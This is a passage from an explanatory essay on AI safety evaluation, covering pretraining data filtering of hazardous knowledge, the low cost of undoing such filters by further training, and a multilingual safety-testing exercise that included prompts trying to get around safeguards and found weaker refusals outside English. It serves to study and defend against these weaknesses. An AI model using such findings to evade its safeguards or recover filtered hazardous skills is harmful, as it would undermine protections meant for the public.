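When Rathi and Radford randomly changed some of the classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much weaker. A stricter cut-off can compensate for a poor classifier, but it discards more useful text. Rathi and Radford also warn that much more capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, in which case filtering would eventually become less effective as models grow. In their experiments, filtering became more effective as models grew, but they only tested models with up to 1.8 billion parameters.

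Filtering also became more effective with size in Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. These models learn to guess hidden parts of a protein, much as BERT guesses hidden words. The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, then tested how well the models ranked the effects of mutations. With all the data, the score for viral proteins rose by 0.196 between the smallest and the largest model, on a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1. With the viral proteins removed, it rose by only 0.071, or

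0.071 ÷ 0.196 ≈ 36% as much.

The 95% range for that figure is wide, from 13% to 60%. For other proteins, the filtered models kept 99% of the improvement. A single virus family, the retroviruses, accounted for most of the damage, while the largest model's scores for the influenza family hardly changed. An average over all viruses is therefore a poor guide to how well a filter works for any particular one.

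Further training on the removed proteins undid the filter's effect, restoring the largest model's performance for at most about $80 of computing time. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable training material.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical text from pretraining and added steps to make the model worse at predicting it. A 1-billion-parameter model treated this way needed over 20 times as many medical tokens to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. Apparently, a model can quickly learn a subject that was merely missing from its training data, probably because it has already learned the language and much of the background.

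### Where the comparison with languages holds

Filters miss some text on a hazardous subject, just as they miss some text in a low-resource language. They may overlook a paragraph in a document about something else, or a classifier may mislabel the text. Models can also make up for some of the removed data by learning from related material. The filtered protein models still improved somewhat on viruses as they got larger, although they had been trained only on other proteins. Similarly, a model that knows English needs less Bengali text to answer questions in Bengali.

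The comparison does not hold for the effect of model size. When Briakou and colleagues removed translations from training, their larger model lost much less of its skill than their smaller one. In the medical and viral experiments, larger models lost more than smaller ones. This is probably because removing translations left plenty of French and English text, from which a larger model could still learn to translate. But a model cannot work out which drug treats an illness from text that mentions neither the drug nor the illness.

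O'Brien and colleagues similarly suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies, such as producing toxic text, which need no precise knowledge. Hacking seems to fall between the two. A filter could remove the details of a particular flaw, but finding a new one takes programming and persistence, which developers want their models to have. The small effect of Moonshot's data removal fits this view, but the effect may also be small because K3 is about 400 times the size of the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and because Moonshot apparently filtered only the later stages of training.

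Reinforcement learning also lets a model learn from practice which attacks succeed, even if no document describes them. A developer who searched all the training text and found no hacking material would still have to examine the practice tasks.

### Why a skill that is not new can still be dangerous

Finding the source of a skill in the training data undermines the claim that the skill arose untaught, but it does not make the skill weaker. PaLM's Bengali was just as useful to a Bengali speaker after researchers found translations in its data. Similarly, a model that learned to attack a program from security manuals can do as much damage as one that worked out the same attack itself.

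A model that has memorised leaked answers to a hacking test may fail against any other target. Moonshot's test uses publicly known software flaws, and the training data could describe some of them. If it does, a high score is weaker evidence that the model can find unknown flaws. The score would still be a warning about known flaws, which many organisations take months to fix. Evaluators should therefore check where a model learned a dangerous skill separately from whether the skill works on new targets, because only the second affects how much harm the model could do now.

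The source of a skill matters for prevention. If the skill depends on a few thousand documents, a developer can remove them before training the next model, but removing documents will achieve much less if the skill comes from general programming ability.

### Whether English tests cover other languages

Most tests of dangerous skills are in English. Models share much of their internal processing between languages, so a skill that appears in an English test will often appear in other languages too, though usually in a weaker form.

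The size of the gap depends on the language. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, an August 2025 report on the model's safety and abilities, gives scores on professionally translated versions of MMLU, a general-knowledge test. The version that reasons at length before answering got about 91% of the questions right in Spanish, 89% in Bengali, 88% in Swahili and 81% in Yoruba, a language of Nigeria. The faster version got about 88% in Spanish and 66% in Yoruba. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

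Bengali was close to Spanish on this test, while Yoruba still lagged. Multiple-choice questions probably understate the gap because they require no writing. The low scores on Parshakov's Komi-Yazva test suggest that the gap can be much larger in very small languages.

English is usually a sensible choice for measuring what a model can do. A model that fails a hacking task in Yoruba may have misunderstood the request, so the failure would not show that it cannot hack. English tests can still miss skills that depend on a particular language, such as writing a convincing fraudulent letter in Bengali.

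Filters for training data have to cover languages other than English. A list of English technical terms will miss many Bengali documents on the same subject, and a model that learns from them may be able to use that knowledge in English. Errors by language identification programs make such documents harder to find in rare languages.

### Joint testing in ten languages

English tests are a poorer guide to a model's safeguards than to its skills, because safeguards, such as training to refuse harmful requests, can carry over less well to other languages. In 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that test AI, examined this in a joint exercise led by Singapore. The report is *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*.

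The participants tested two open-weight models in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around safeguards. Another language model graded the answers, and people who knew the languages also reviewed them.

Safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English, but the differences depended on the type of harm as well as the language. The exercise covered only two models, neither among the strongest even at the time, so it is more useful as a guide to running such tests than as evidence of how safe current models are.

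One of its main lessons concerns automatic grading. The grading model agreed with the human reviewers better in some languages than in others, and this can distort a comparison. Suppose that a share u of a model's answers is harmful, and that the grader catches a share d of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones. It will report a harmful share of

u × d + (1 − u) × f.

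Take invented figures in which 10% of the English answers and 15% of the Telugu answers are harmful. The grader catches 95% of the harmful answers in English but only 60% in Telugu, and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones in both. The reported shares are

- English: 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.02 ≈ 11.3%
- Telugu: 0.15 × 0.60 + 0.85 × 0.02 ≈ 10.7%

The model would look slightly safer in Telugu, even though it gives 50% more harmful answers in that language. Testers can correct for this by having fluent speakers grade a random sample of answers in each language, then using those grades to estimate d and f. The sample has to include enough harmful answers, which can mean grading several hundred answers in all.

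Human reviewers may also disagree about how to grade an answer that begins with a warning and then partly helps, so the report recommends giving them clearer instructions. It also recommends testing the grading model's instructions before relying on them, and adapting prompts to local circumstances instead of translating them word for word. A literal translation may describe a crime or an official document that does not exist in the country. The model's answer would then reveal little about how it handles requests that people there actually make.
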